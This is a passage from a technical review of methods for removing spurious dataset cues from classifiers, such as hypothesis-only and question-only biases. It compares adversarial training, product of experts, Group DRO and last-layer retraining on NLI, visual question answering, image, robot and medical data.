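Accuracy on SNLI-hard, where the known cues mislead, fell with both methods, though it should have risen if they had worked as intended. This may be partly because Belinkov and colleagues chose the settings on SNLI's own validation data, where the cues help. They suggest that SNLI-hard may still contain cues, or that the encoder lost useful information about the hypothesis. Lost information seems a likely explanation for the drop with premise swapping, which lowered accuracy by twice as many points on SNLI-hard as on the full test set.

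They then froze the hypothesis encoders and trained new probes to predict the label. The probes did nearly as well as a classifier trained from scratch on hypotheses alone, so the adversary's poor score was misleading, as Elazar and Goldberg had found with tweets. Even a probe on an untrained, random encoder reached 63.3%, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. The encoders used pretrained word vectors that stayed fixed throughout training, so the adversary could not remove the cue from the vectors themselves. Premise swapping with strong settings brought the probe's score below that of the random encoder, but it greatly reduced performance on the inference task.

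They also looked at ten words that strongly indicate contradiction, including "sleeping", "nobody" and "empty". With one setting of premise swapping, the model's tendency to predict contradiction for these words fell by between 43% and 88%. With a stronger setting, it rose for seven of the ten. The adversary had little consistent effect.

#### Transfer to other datasets

The results on other datasets look better. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Belinkov and colleagues tested the SNLI-trained models on 12 targets, including SNLI-hard. The adversary improved accuracy on nine of them, and the average gain across all 12 was 1.2 points. More than a third of the total gain came from one dataset, SPR (+6.5). For each target, they chose the best of 36 settings using labelled development data from that target. The best of that many will often beat a single ordinary model by a point or so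 through luck alone, so most of these gains are hard to interpret.

Premise swapping improved only five targets but produced the largest gains, including 17.3 points on ADD-ONE-RTE. The model with that gain scored about 34.6% on SNLI, 49.6 points below the ordinary model and no better than always giving the same answer. It had evidently stopped doing inference, and probably did well on ADD-ONE-RTE because one answer is much more common there.

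The results across targets partly support the intended explanation. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI did better than always guessing the most common answer on MultiNLI, a more varied dataset with similar cues, but not on the other targets tested this way. The adversary's gains were small on MultiNLI, as expected if it removes cues that the two datasets share, and its gain was large on SPR, whose cues are very different. Stronger settings raised the gain on SICK from 1.8 to 11.0 points, but accuracy on this three-way task was still only 36.6%. They also lowered accuracy on SNLI-hard by 4.2 points.

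#### More adversaries

In *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020) tried to fix the leakage by training the encoder against up to 20 linear adversaries at once, averaging their losses. They then froze the encoder and trained 20 new linear probes. The table gives the best probe's accuracy in each case.

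| Adversaries in training | 256 dimensions | 512 dimensions | 1,024 dimensions | 2,048 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 65% | 66% | 66% |
| One | 44% | 52% | 58% | 62% |
| Five | 42% | 45% | 53% | 58% |
| Ten | 43% | 44% | 52% | 57% |
| Twenty | 44% | 44% | 52% | 53% |

Larger vectors leak more of the cue and need more adversaries, presumably because the encoder has more dimensions in which to encode it. This helps explain the earlier result, since Belinkov and colleagues used one adversary with 2,048-dimensional vectors. With one adversary, leakage fell substantially only when λ was so large that task accuracy collapsed, whereas with 20 adversaries task accuracy held up even at the largest values of λ.

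Stacey and colleagues argue that if a linear classifier can't relearn the bias, a model with a linear classifier can't be using it. But 53% is still far above the 34% from always guessing the most common label, and the reduction applies only to linear probes. After training against ten linear adversaries with 2,048 dimensions, a linear probe reached 56% accuracy and a non-linear one 66%. With five adversaries and 512 dimensions, the figures were 44% and 66%. The non-linear probes did as well as linear probes had on encoders trained without an adversary. Training against non-linear adversaries lowered the non-linear probes' accuracy only to 62% and 60%.

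They compared the accuracy of one adversary, the ensemble, and product of experts on 13 test sets, including SNLI itself. Product of experts uses a hypothesis-only model to change how much each training example counts. The last three columns give the change from ordinary training in percentage points.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Product of experts | One adversary | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
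| SNLI | 83.3% | −3.9 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| SNLI-hard | 65.7% | +4.2 | +1.2 | +1.7 |
| FN+ | 38.4% | +0.7 | +6.8 | +12.2 |
| SPR | 30.4% | +9.2 | +10.3 | +13.5 |
| Mean of all 13 | | +1.2 | +1.6 | +2.5 |
| Mean without FN+ and SPR | | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.6 |

Most of the ensemble's average gain comes from FN+ and SPR, two-way tasks on which chance accuracy is 50%. The ordinary model scored 38.4% and 30.4% on them, and the ensemble scored 50.6% and 43.9%. Reversing every answer of the ordinary model would have given 61.6% and 69.6%. The two largest gains therefore show that the model's errors became less systematic, but not that it became good at inference. On the other 11 test sets, all three methods gained about half a point on average.

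Differences between implementations are larger than these effects. Belinkov and colleagues' ordinary InferSent model scored 50.9% on FN+ and 52.5% on SPR, while Stacey and colleagues' scored 38.4% and 30.4%. On SICK, Belinkov and colleagues' model scored lower, with 25.6% against 50.6%.

SNLI-hard is the most relevant comparison because it has the same style and subject matter as the training data. Stacey and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. The gain from 20 adversaries was statistically significant (*p* = 0.015), but the gain from one was not (*p* = 0.07). This is better evidence than the average over datasets, but the gain is under two points. The resulting score of 67.4% is also slightly below the 68.0% that Belinkov and colleagues got from ordinary training.

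### Results on visual questions

Ramakrishnan and colleagues used VQA-CP, the benchmark in which common training answers become rare in the test set. Their adversary was a small network that received the question vector and predicted the answer. They also added a term that rewards a large difference in entropy between the adversary's answer and the full model's, so that the answer is uncertain given the question alone and more certain once the picture is added. They trained only the question encoder on this term, because the other parts could satisfy it by making their outputs more extreme.

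They tested two networks: SAN, an older design, and the stronger UpDn, which works from objects detected in the picture. On version 2 of the benchmark, the test accuracies were:

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversary | Entropy term | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | 25.0% | 27.2% | 25.8% | 33.3% |
| UpDn | 39.7% | 40.1% | 40.4% | 41.2% |

The adversary alone helped little, and the stronger network benefited less. With both terms, UpDn gained 1.4 points overall, but its accuracy rose from 42.3% to 65.5% on yes/no questions and fell from 46.1% to 35.5% on "other" questions, which are neither yes/no nor counting questions. The entropy term made training less sensitive to λ. Without it, SAN's accuracy began to fall once λ passed about 0.2.

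Ramakrishnan and colleagues report that the question-only network's accuracy on the training set fell from 24.8% to 13.9%. This drop is measured on the trained adversary, so it could overstate how much information the encoder removed.

Grand and Belinkov applied the adversary to another network, Pythia, without the entropy term. They also held out a tenth of the training data, which lets us compare the same model on familiar and reversed answer frequencies. These are the results on version 1:

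| Questions | Reversed test: ordinary | Reversed test: adversary | In-domain: ordinary | In-domain: adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 42.58% | 77.64% | 86.98% | 65.32% |
| Number | 14.16% | 13.21% | 40.06% | 32.95% |
| Other | 42.71% | 26.97% | 56.41% | 37.22% |
| All | 37.87% | 45.69% | 65.79% | 46.94% |

The whole improvement comes from yes/no questions. Accuracy on "other" questions fell sharply on both tests, so giving up a cue that only works in-domain can't explain the loss. The errors suggest that the question encoder lost the kind of information that Ramakrishnan and colleagues had warned about. Asked what animal was in a picture, the model answered "beach". Another common error was to name a striking feature of the picture that was unrelated to the question. With one image, the model responded to the colour of a bright orange parrot instead of the part of the picture that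 the question was about.

Without a warm-up, the adversary lowered test accuracy on version 2 from 38.80% to 36.33%, and none of the settings Grand and Belinkov tried beat ordinary training. When they left out the adversary's gradient for the first 2,000 iterations and then raised its weight over the next 4,000, test accuracy reached 42.33%, though in-domain accuracy still fell from 67.76% to 56.90%. The warm-up reduced noise in the early gradients. It didn't help on version 1, where the ordinary network starts to overfit about twice as quickly. Grand and Belinkov suspect that the adversary has to start early there.

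### How much of the gain is real

Some of the improvement on yes/no questions probably comes from the model using the cue in reverse. About 90% of the training questions in version 1 that begin "Is there a" have the answer "no", and the test set reverses this. The adversarial model's accuracy on these questions rose from 16.8% to 93.4%, which a model could also achieve by nearly always answering "yes". Grand and Belinkov take the 77.64% overall score on yes/no questions as a sign that the model has partly learned to answer without language priors. But a model that ignored the wording should do about equally well on both tests, and the adversarial model did 12 points better on the reversed test.

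Both teams lacked a suitable validation set and chose settings on the test set, which also favours overcorrection. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* measures how far overcorrection can go, using methods that are useless by design. One draws answers at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to their training frequencies for that type of question. Another takes an ordinary model and excludes its highest-scoring answer. The next table compares both on version 2 with a random-picture penalty and with Grand and Belinkov's adversary.

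| Method | Test: yes/no | Test: number | Test: other | In-domain: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UpDn | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% | 64.7% |
| Random answers, inverted frequencies | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| UpDn, top answer forbidden | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% | 30.9% |
| Random-picture penalty, λ = 5 | 75.1% | 24.3% | 46.0% | 59.3% |
| Random-picture penalty, λ = 12 | 83.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% | 54.2% |
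| Adversary with warm-up | 59.7% | 14.8% | 40.8% | 56.9% |

Random guessing, which doesn't use the pictures, scored more than 23 points higher than the adversary on yes/no questions. A gain on those questions is therefore not evidence that a model has learned to use the pictures.

The random-picture penalty, which resembles premise swapping, pairs each question with a picture from another question and lowers the probability of the original answer. At λ = 12 it had the best overall test score in the comparison, 55.4%, but nearly all of its advantage over ordinary training came from yes/no and number questions. At λ = 5, accuracy on "other" questions rose by two points on the test set and fell by 2.3 in-domain. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* treats the test-set gain as a possible real improvement and recommends that researchers judge methods on "other" questions alone, because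 random guessing can't answer them. On those questions, the adversary with warm-up scored nearly four points below the ordinary Pythia network.

The usual in-domain check hid the loss of accuracy. Ramakrishnan and colleagues reported that UpDn lost only 0.7 points on the standard dataset, VQA v2, but they had first retrained it on that dataset. VQA v2 pairs each question with two pictures that have different answers, so "yes" and "no" are about equally common, and a method that inverts answer frequencies has little to invert. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* therefore recommends testing the same trained model on both in-domain and out-of-distribution data. Retraining doesn't fully explain the small loss, though, because Grand and Belinkov also retrained their own models on the standard datasets and still found losses of more than ten points. They couldn't account for the difference.

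### What text researchers use now

The half-input adversary was a response to missing cue labels, which language models can now help supply. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) ask a language model to propose possible cues as short programs, such as a check for "never" in the hypothesis. They keep the cues that correlate with a label in two separate samples. Another model then edits sentences to remove each cue while preserving the label, and a cue counts as a shortcut only if the classifier's prediction shifts. On MultiNLI, this confirmed nine of ten candidate cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pretrained model. Neither model relied on one of the cues, even though it multiplied the odds of its label by ten.

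Ravuru and Srivastava then compared several remedies, none of which was a gradient-reversal adversary. Product of experts did best on NLI. During training, it multiplies the main model's probabilities by those of a model that sees only the cue, then rescales them to sum to one. Unlike adversarial training, it doesn't try to make the cue-only model fail.

Suppose the cue model is given "Nobody is sleeping", an example from *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), and assigns a probability of 0.9 to contradiction and 0.05 to each of the other labels. The main model assigns one third to each label, so the product of the two predictions equals the cue model's prediction. If contradiction is correct, the gradient on the main model's score for that label is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, compared with −0.67 in ordinary training. If entailment is correct, the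 gradient on its score is −0.95. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where the cue points to the wrong label, and its encoder can still represent the word "nobody". Only the main model is used at test time.

The NLI test was HANS, where each hypothesis reuses words from the premise whether or not the hypothesis follows from it. There are two possible answers, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

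| Training | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| Product of experts | 63.8% | 78.0% |
| Product of experts with reweighting | 65.0% | 78.6% |

The reweighted version lowered BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI by at most 1.2 points. The difference between the two versions is well within the variation between random seeds. Switching from BERT to RoBERTa helped more than any remedy applied to BERT. LEACE, the linear eraser discussed earlier, lowered BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI by about 15 points.

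The ranking changed on CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the cue is a mention of a group such as a religion. Retraining only BERT's last layer on balanced groups, which had brought no improvement on NLI, raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 66.0% for product of experts. RoBERTa started out worse than BERT here, at 55.7%, so better pretraining doesn't remove every shortcut.

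Other recent methods change the training data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* combines new examples written by a language model with balanced sampling. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes large language models on data altered so that the cue no longer helps predict the answer. On the HANS examples where word overlap misleads, the resulting models assigned a low probability to the correct answer much less often than models with ordinary fine-tuning.

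Topic or style cues are hard to write as a short program, and Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their method misses them. A hypothesis-only model can learn such cues without anyone describing them, and product of experts can use that model without making the encoder discard the hypothesis.

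## Image models with planted cues, and simpler uses of the same labels

Cues are easy to plant in images. An experimenter can convert half of a photo collection to greyscale, which gives every image a known attribute, and can build a balanced test set from the same photographs. Adversarial training needs these attribute labels, but they have other uses, four of which are common enough to serve as competing methods.

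Rebalancing can either weight the examples, as described earlier, or change how often each one appears in training. Oversampling repeats the conflicting photographs, which encourages the network to memorise them. Subsampling the bird data would keep 25 photographs from each of the four groups and discard the other 900.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, trains a network to minimise the loss of the group with the highest loss instead of the average loss. It raises a group's weight when that group's loss is high. As Delzer and Bender explain, this achieves little if the network memorises the small groups, because their training loss then falls to zero anyway. Group DRO therefore needs strong regularisation, such as a heavy penalty on large network weights or stopping training early.

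One can also train a separate classifier for each attribute value, on top of a shared encoder. Photographs with water update only the water classifier, and photographs with land update only the land classifier. The background never varies within each set, so it can't help tell the birds apart. Each classifier learns how common the two bird types are in its own set, but adding the two scores, which are log odds, cancels this out. For the bird in the earlier odds example, whose own features favour a landbird by 3 to 1, the water classifier gives about 6 to 1 for a waterbird and the land classifier gives 57 to 1 for a landbird. Adding the log odds multiplies the odds, which gives 9 to 1 for a landbird, whatever the background.

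Last-layer retraining takes an ordinary network and trains a new final layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group, keeping the other layers frozen. Only this small set needs attribute labels.

### Colour against greyscale

Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, compared several of these methods on CIFAR-10S. They made its training set by turning some of 50,000 small photographs grey. The photographs fall into ten classes, such as deer and horses. Five classes are 95% colour, and the other five are 95% grey. The test set contains every photograph once in colour and once in grey, so each class is half colour and half grey.

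An ordinary network scored 89.0% on the colour photographs, while a network trained only on grey photographs scored 93.0%. The ordinary network had more information, but it had learned to favour the five mostly coloured classes whenever it saw a colour photograph.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the grey photographs with pictures of the same classes from ImageNet, so that the cue was the source of the picture. A third experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, with 39 attributes such as "smiling" as labels and sex as the cue. The CelebA column gives mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks faces with an attribute above faces without it. Wang and colleagues reweighted this measure so that men and women with each attribute count equally.

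| Method | Colour cue | Source cue | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5% | 79.4% | 74.7 |
| Adversary, uniform target | 83.8% | 74.1% | 71.9 |
| Adversary on the output, gradient reversal | 84.1% | 73.1% | – |
| Oversampling | 89.1% | 78.6% | 77.6 |
| One classifier per attribute value | 92.0% | 83.5% | 76.3 |

Adversarial training did worse than ordinary training in every comparison. On CelebA, Wang and colleagues excluded adversarial models if sex could be predicted from their representations almost as well as before, since those models were essentially ordinary ones. From the rest they chose the model with the best validation score, and it scored 2.8 points lower than the ordinary model.

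Part of the loss on CIFAR-10S may come from the training settings rather than the adversary. Wang and colleagues trained the adversarial models with a different optimiser from the other models, at a much lower learning rate and for 500 passes through the data instead of 200.

Their explanation is redundant encoding, meaning that other features can reveal the attribute. A model can guess that a loan applicant who has worked as a nurse is probably a woman, but it also needs the employment history to assess the loan. In CIFAR-10S, the class predicts the colour 95% of the time, so the encoder can hide colour by making the classes harder to distinguish. A plot of the representations showed that colour and grey images were mixed together, but the classes were also less distinct.

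Marginal independence conflicts with accuracy here as it did for the birds, with the same 95% agreement. By the earlier calculation, a classifier whose output was fully independent of colour in the training data could score at most about 76% on a balanced test. Both adversarial models scored about 84%, so neither can have reached independence. A newly trained probe still classified images as colour or grey with 78.2% accuracy, down from 99.0%.

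Wang and colleagues also trained a network only on colour photographs, without the skewed data. A linear probe on its representation still separated colour from grey images with 82% accuracy. They infer that useful features naturally carry some colour information, and that removing it therefore hurts performance. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because a representation can contain information that the task doesn't require.

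#### Why separate classifiers did better

A classifier trained with cue labels can correct for the cue. Wang and colleagues first trained a single classifier with 20 outputs, one for each combination of class and colour. They divided each output by how common its combination was in training, then added the two outputs for each class, which gave 90.3% accuracy. Without the division, accuracy was 87.3%. They object that this design has to learn a useless distinction, such as that between a colour cat and a grey cat. Separate classifiers for colour and grey images avoid this, and because they share an encoder, the encoder still learns from all the images.

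Adding the two scores was essential. When Wang and colleagues used only the classifier that matched the test image's colour, accuracy dropped to 88.9%, even after they corrected for how common the classes were. For each mostly grey class, the colour classifier was trained on only 250 examples, while the grey classifier was trained on 4,750. Adding their scores lets the better-trained classifier contribute on those classes.

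The ranking of the methods depends on the data. Oversampling was the best method on CelebA, where on average 80% of the faces with a given attribute belong to one sex, so each rare combination of attribute and sex has more examples. On the source cue it did slightly worse than ordinary training, because the network overfitted the few repeated pictures. Even on CIFAR-10S, oversampling scored only 79.2% without random cropping and flipping of the images.

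Separate classifiers also need enough data. *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation* (2021) reports that they scored only 59.25% on colour images after training on a smaller version of CIFAR-10S. Their bias score, which measures how unevenly a model's predictions of each class divide between colour and grey images, rose by 575%. Wang and colleagues had measured a score of 0.004 on the full data, so the new score would be about 0.027, still well below the 0.074 they found for ordinary training. The smaller dataset seems to have hurt recognition in general more than it increased reliance on the shortcut.

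### When the adversary recognises the class instead of the cue

Kurmi, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Based Activations for Accurate Bias-Free Learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10S experiment with gradient reversal and measured accuracy separately on aligned and conflicting images:

| Method | Aligned | Conflicting | Mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.75% | 82.30% | 88.43% | 12.45 |
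| Gradient reversal | 86.98% | 86.61% | 86.80% | 0.37 |
| One classifier per attribute value | 92.38% | 91.86% | 92.12% | 0.52 |
| Gradient reversal with masking | 91.95% | 92.05% | 92.00% | 0.10 |

The adversary almost closed the gap between aligned and conflicting images, as intended, but mainly by lowering accuracy on the aligned ones, which fell by 7.8 points while accuracy on the conflicting ones rose by 4.3. The adversarial model is therefore more accurate overall than the ordinary one only if fewer than about 36% of the test images are aligned. Separate classifiers closed the gap almost as completely, but gained 9.6 points on conflicting images and lost only 2.4 on aligned ones.

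To find out why, Kurmi and colleagues measured the adversary's accuracy. It predicted colour better for aligned images than for conflicting ones when given an ordinary model's representation, which suggests that it was partly inferring colour from class. If most deer in the training data are grey, for example, an adversary that can identify deer will usually be right to predict "grey" for them. During adversarial training, its accuracy on conflicting images fell below chance, as expected if it relied increasingly on class. The encoder could then increase the adversary's loss by making deer harder to identify, which also makes the task classifier less accurate.

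Their remedy hides some features from the task classifier during training. For each image, they calculate how a small increase in each feature would change the adversary's score for its prediction. If the adversary predicts the colour correctly, the features that raise this score probably carry colour information, so they set those features to zero. If the prediction is wrong, the class probably caused the error, so they keep the features that raise the score and zero out the ones that lower it. For example, if the adversary classifies a greyscale image of a horse as a colour image, they keep the features that make it look like a horse.

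Masking raised mean accuracy from 86.80% to 92.00%, about level with separate classifiers. Treating the adversary's right and wrong answers differently mostly affects the gap. Hiding its preferred features whether or not its answer was right gave 91.32% and a gap of 1.45 points. Hiding them when it was right and hiding nothing when it was wrong gave 90.37% and a gap of 0.63 points. The rule requires the true attribute of each image, and Kurmi and colleagues don't explain what replaces it at test time. They also don't test the more obvious remedy of giving the adversary the class label, so that recognising the deer wouldn't help it predict the attribute.

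### Coloured digits and faces

Kurmi and colleagues ran the same methods on other data. CIFAR-I uses ImageNet pictures as the second source, as in the earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues. In Colored MNIST, each of the ten handwritten digits has its own colour in 95% of the training images. The last two columns show results for CelebA tasks with sex as the cue. All figures are for balanced tests.

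| Method | CIFAR-I | Colored MNIST | Hair colour | Heavy makeup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.67% | 77.63% | 73.97% | 61.95% |
| Gradient reversal | 80.63% | 80.35% | 78.08% | 62.93% |
| One classifier per attribute value | 83.26% | 65.82% | 85.11% | 61.56% |
| Group DRO | – | 84.50% | 85.55% | 62.76% |
| Learning from Failure | 71.93% | 85.39% | 84.55% | 64.69% |
| Gradient reversal with masking | 84.41% | 87.92% | 86.98% | 65.64% |

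Gradient reversal beat ordinary training on all four, by one to four points. The CIFAR-I result contradicts that of Wang and colleagues, who found that adversarial training lowered accuracy by more than five points on what seems to be the same task. The implementation evidently matters as much as the decision to use an adversary.

Gradient reversal removed little of the shortcut on hair colour. Accuracy on conflicting faces, such as blond men, rose from 57.35% to 62.75%, while Group DRO reached 81.41%. The gap between aligned and conflicting faces shrank only from 33 to 31 points. No method did well on heavy makeup, where the best accuracy on conflicting faces was 49.79%.

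On the coloured digits, separate classifiers reached only 45.39% accuracy at 98% agreement between digit and colour, compared with 62.29% for ordinary training and 64.83% for gradient reversal. The separate classifiers probably did worse because there are ten colours. About 95% of the images that update the red classifier show a single digit, and each of the other nine digits makes up only about 0.6%. Adding the ten classifiers together evidently doesn't correct this imbalance.

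*Learning from Failure* needs no attribute labels at all. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train two networks side by side. The loss of the first emphasises examples that it already classifies confidently, so it comes to depend on whichever feature is easiest to learn. The second gives each example the weight

first network's loss / (first network's loss + second network's loss).

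A digit in its usual colour might have losses of 0.1 and 0.9, and so a weight of 0.1, while one in a misleading colour might have losses of 3 and 1, and so a weight of 0.75. The method beat gradient reversal on three of the four datasets in the table, but scored only 79.49% on CIFAR-10S, nine points below ordinary training. Colour in CIFAR-10S only narrows the choice to five classes, so the first network can't classify aligned images from colour alone, and its errors don't reliably identify the conflicting images.

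Nam and colleagues also found that a cue does harm only if it is easier to learn than the label. When digit and colour agreed in 99% of training images, a network trained to recognise digits scored 50.34% on a balanced test, but one trained to recognise colours scored 99.97%, even though the digit predicted the colour just as well as the colour predicted the digit. Kurmi and colleagues report exactly the same figures as Nam and colleagues for ordinary training and Group DRO on Colored MNIST, so they probably copied them and ran only their own adversaries. The adversary's advantage of 2.7 points over ordinary training may therefore partly reflect differences between the two set-ups.

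### The right features may already be there

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, questioned whether the encoder needs correcting. They trained a network normally on Waterbirds, then tested it on the same birds against a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced data. Even a network trained without conflicting photographs scored 94% on the grey backgrounds, but only 38.4% on the original test. The networks had learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background when it was visible.

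Retraining the final layer was enough to change those weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy on two image datasets and on MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset in which negation is the cue.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA hair colour | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| Balanced subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
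| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

With the groups weighted as in training, average accuracy on familiar data fell modestly, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA.

These networks had all been pretrained on large general datasets, and may have learned to recognise birds there. But Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results without pretraining, using pictures that join a simple digit (the cue) to a harder image that determines the label. When the digit and label agreed in no more than 99% of training pictures, a new final layer predicted the label almost as accurately as a network trained without the cue. It failed to do so in the hardest version, a digit joined to a photograph of a car or truck, when the digit and label always agreed. Retraining the final layer also did little to stop an ImageNet classifier from judging objects by their texture.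 On pictures where shape and texture conflict, it raised the share of decisions that followed shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training a whole network on pictures without natural textures gave 81.4%.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) examined earlier reports that retraining helps even when the new data contain the same imbalance as the training set. It found no improvement over ordinary training when the group proportions were really the same. Retraining helped when the data were better balanced or when weights balanced the groups indirectly. Last-layer retraining is thus a form of rebalancing that takes little compute, and it works because the encoder has already learned the necessary features.

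The encoder can also limit how well last-layer retraining works. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) explain that many image networks average each feature over the whole picture before the final layer. If the same feature responds to the digit in one place and the car in another, the average mixes them, and no choice of final weights can separate them. Chew and Wang replaced each half of the picture in turn and compared how much the output changed. The half with the real object accounted for 69.9% of the change in an ordinary network and 81.6% after last-layer retraining. When they replaced the average with a small trainable module that chooses which parts of the picture to use, the figure rose to 95.2%, about the same as for a network trained without the shortcut. This remedy depends on the cue and the object being in different places, so it would probably help less with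 a cue like greyscale, which covers the whole picture.

### When conflicting examples are very rare

Most of these results come from datasets with hundreds of conflicting examples, or from balanced validation sets. Delzer and Bender tested a harder case in their reproducibility study, where most training sets had 800 images, with only eight in each small group, and the validation sets had two per small group. They tried to correct ordinary networks with Group DRO, last-layer retraining and three methods that draw on techniques for explaining a network's decisions, but did not test an adversary.

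The next table averages the balanced accuracy over their nine experiments, in which the methods had the true attribute labels wherever they needed them.

| Method | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% |
| Projecting out the cue's direction | 75.2% |
| Penalising sensitivity to the cue's direction | 78.9% |
| Adding edited images | 84.1% |

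Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender reused training images for it to give every method the same data, although its developers recommend new ones. In most cases the network already classified all 32 selected images correctly, so there was almost no error to learn from. But on a set of microscope images with 93 examples per group, retraining raised balanced accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%.

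The winning method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, had the advantage of creating the missing conflicting examples with a teacher's help. It uses an image generator to edit each picture until the network changes its answer, and the teacher then judges whether the object itself has changed. If only the cue has changed, the method adds the edited picture to the training set with its original label. The teacher in these experiments was a second network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. The method therefore needs no attribute labels, but it does need a teacher that can judge thousands of edited images correctly. Its strong performance fits the earlier experiment with cats and dogs, where adding conflicting examples helped far more than any choice of penalty.

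Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain the attribute labels automatically by grouping images according to which parts influenced the network's decision. They got usable labels for only about half the datasets, and in one of those, only 20% of the labels in a small group were correct. Such errors would also affect an adversary trained on these labels.

### Robots that ignore their instructions

Rebalancing and Group DRO can't help if there are no conflicting examples, because there is no small group to favour. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, studied this situation in robots that receive camera images and a written instruction. Each experiment had two tasks, and in training each task always came with its own visual cue. In one simulation, the robot had to put a cube on the left or the right mat, and the background was brown for one task and white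 for the other. A robot trained on such data can do well without reading the instruction.

Their method, task scrubbing, is adversarial training with gradient reversal. The adversary is trained to predict the task from the visual part of the representation. Like the adversaries that were given only the hypothesis or the question, it is given half the input and predicts what the other half should determine. The method needs task labels but not cue labels.

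The cue and the task agree completely, so making the visual part independent of the cue would normally hide the answer too. But here the instruction still states the task, and the adversary doesn't act directly on the instruction. The visual part only has to keep what the robot needs to carry out the task, such as the position of the cube.

The success rates below are for matched trials, which pair each task with its training cue, and crossed trials, which swap the cues. SmolVLA, SmolVLA-V1, π0 and π0.5 are different robot models.

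| Cue and model | Matched: ordinary | Matched: scrubbed | Crossed: ordinary | Crossed: scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera angle (simulated), SmolVLA | 62% | 74% | 10% | 73% |
| Camera angle (simulated), π0 | 70% | 69% | 0% | 48% |
| Camera angle (simulated), π0.5 | 66% | 45% | 0% | 28% |
| Background (simulated), SmolVLA | 98% | 95% | 5% | 86% |
| Background (simulated), π0 | 94% | 85% | 0% | 62% |
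| Background (simulated), π0.5 | 97% | 57% | 0% | 39% |
| Cup colour and background (real), SmolVLA | 100% | 97.5% | 47.5% | 92.5% |
| Cup colour and background (real), SmolVLA-V1 | 100% | 97.5% | 0% | 100% |

The gains on crossed trials are much larger than any from adversaries in the image experiments above. With the camera-angle cue, π0 attempted the wrong task in 99% of crossed trials before scrubbing and in none afterwards. SmolVLA never attempted the wrong task in either simulation, even without scrubbing, so something else caused its low scores on crossed trials. Scrubbing reduced that problem too.

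The method was less reliable on π0.5. With the camera-angle cue, it worked in two of three training runs, and in the third the robot still followed the cue in about 90% of crossed trials. Gerigk and colleagues chose the strength of the adversary partly by success on crossed trials, which a developer without crossed trials couldn't do. The real-robot figures come from one training run per condition, with 40 crossed trials each.

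Scrubbing did not remove the cue. Although the adversary's accuracy fell to chance or below during training, linear probes trained afterwards could still identify the task from the visual representation. Gerigk and colleagues suggest that the adversary keeps changing how the visual part encodes the task, so the rest of the network learns to rely on the instruction, which stays the same. If so, adversarial training works here because of the instability that is usually considered a drawback. Penalising attention to the images instead was less effective. It made the internal representation of the action depend mostly on the instruction, but π0 still attempted the wrong task in 68% of crossed trials.

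## Medical images: confounders, hospitals and patient groups

Hospitals already record many of the labels that an adversary needs. A scan usually comes with the patient's age and sex, the hospital's name and often the scanner model, all of which can correlate with the diagnosis. In *CIV-DG*, Bai, Su and Nie (2026) explain that specialist hospitals receive more patients with rare or complex diseases, so any mark that a hospital's equipment leaves on its images helps predict the disease. The mark stops helping when the model is used at a different hospital. *ShortKit-ML* cites further examples, such as scanner models that strongly predict hip fractures and classifiers that rely on visible chest drains. Pooling datasets can make the correlation almost perfect. Müller and Berens cite a widely used collection of COVID-19 chest X-rays in which almost all the positive cases came from one source,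 while the negative cases came from other hospitals and periods.

Medical researchers call an attribute a confounder if it affects both the image and the diagnosis. Age, for example, makes many diseases more likely and also changes how a healthy brain looks, whereas a lake in the background of a photo doesn't affect whether a bird is a waterbird. An adversary that simply removes information about age may therefore remove evidence of the disease.

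### Training the adversary on one diagnostic group

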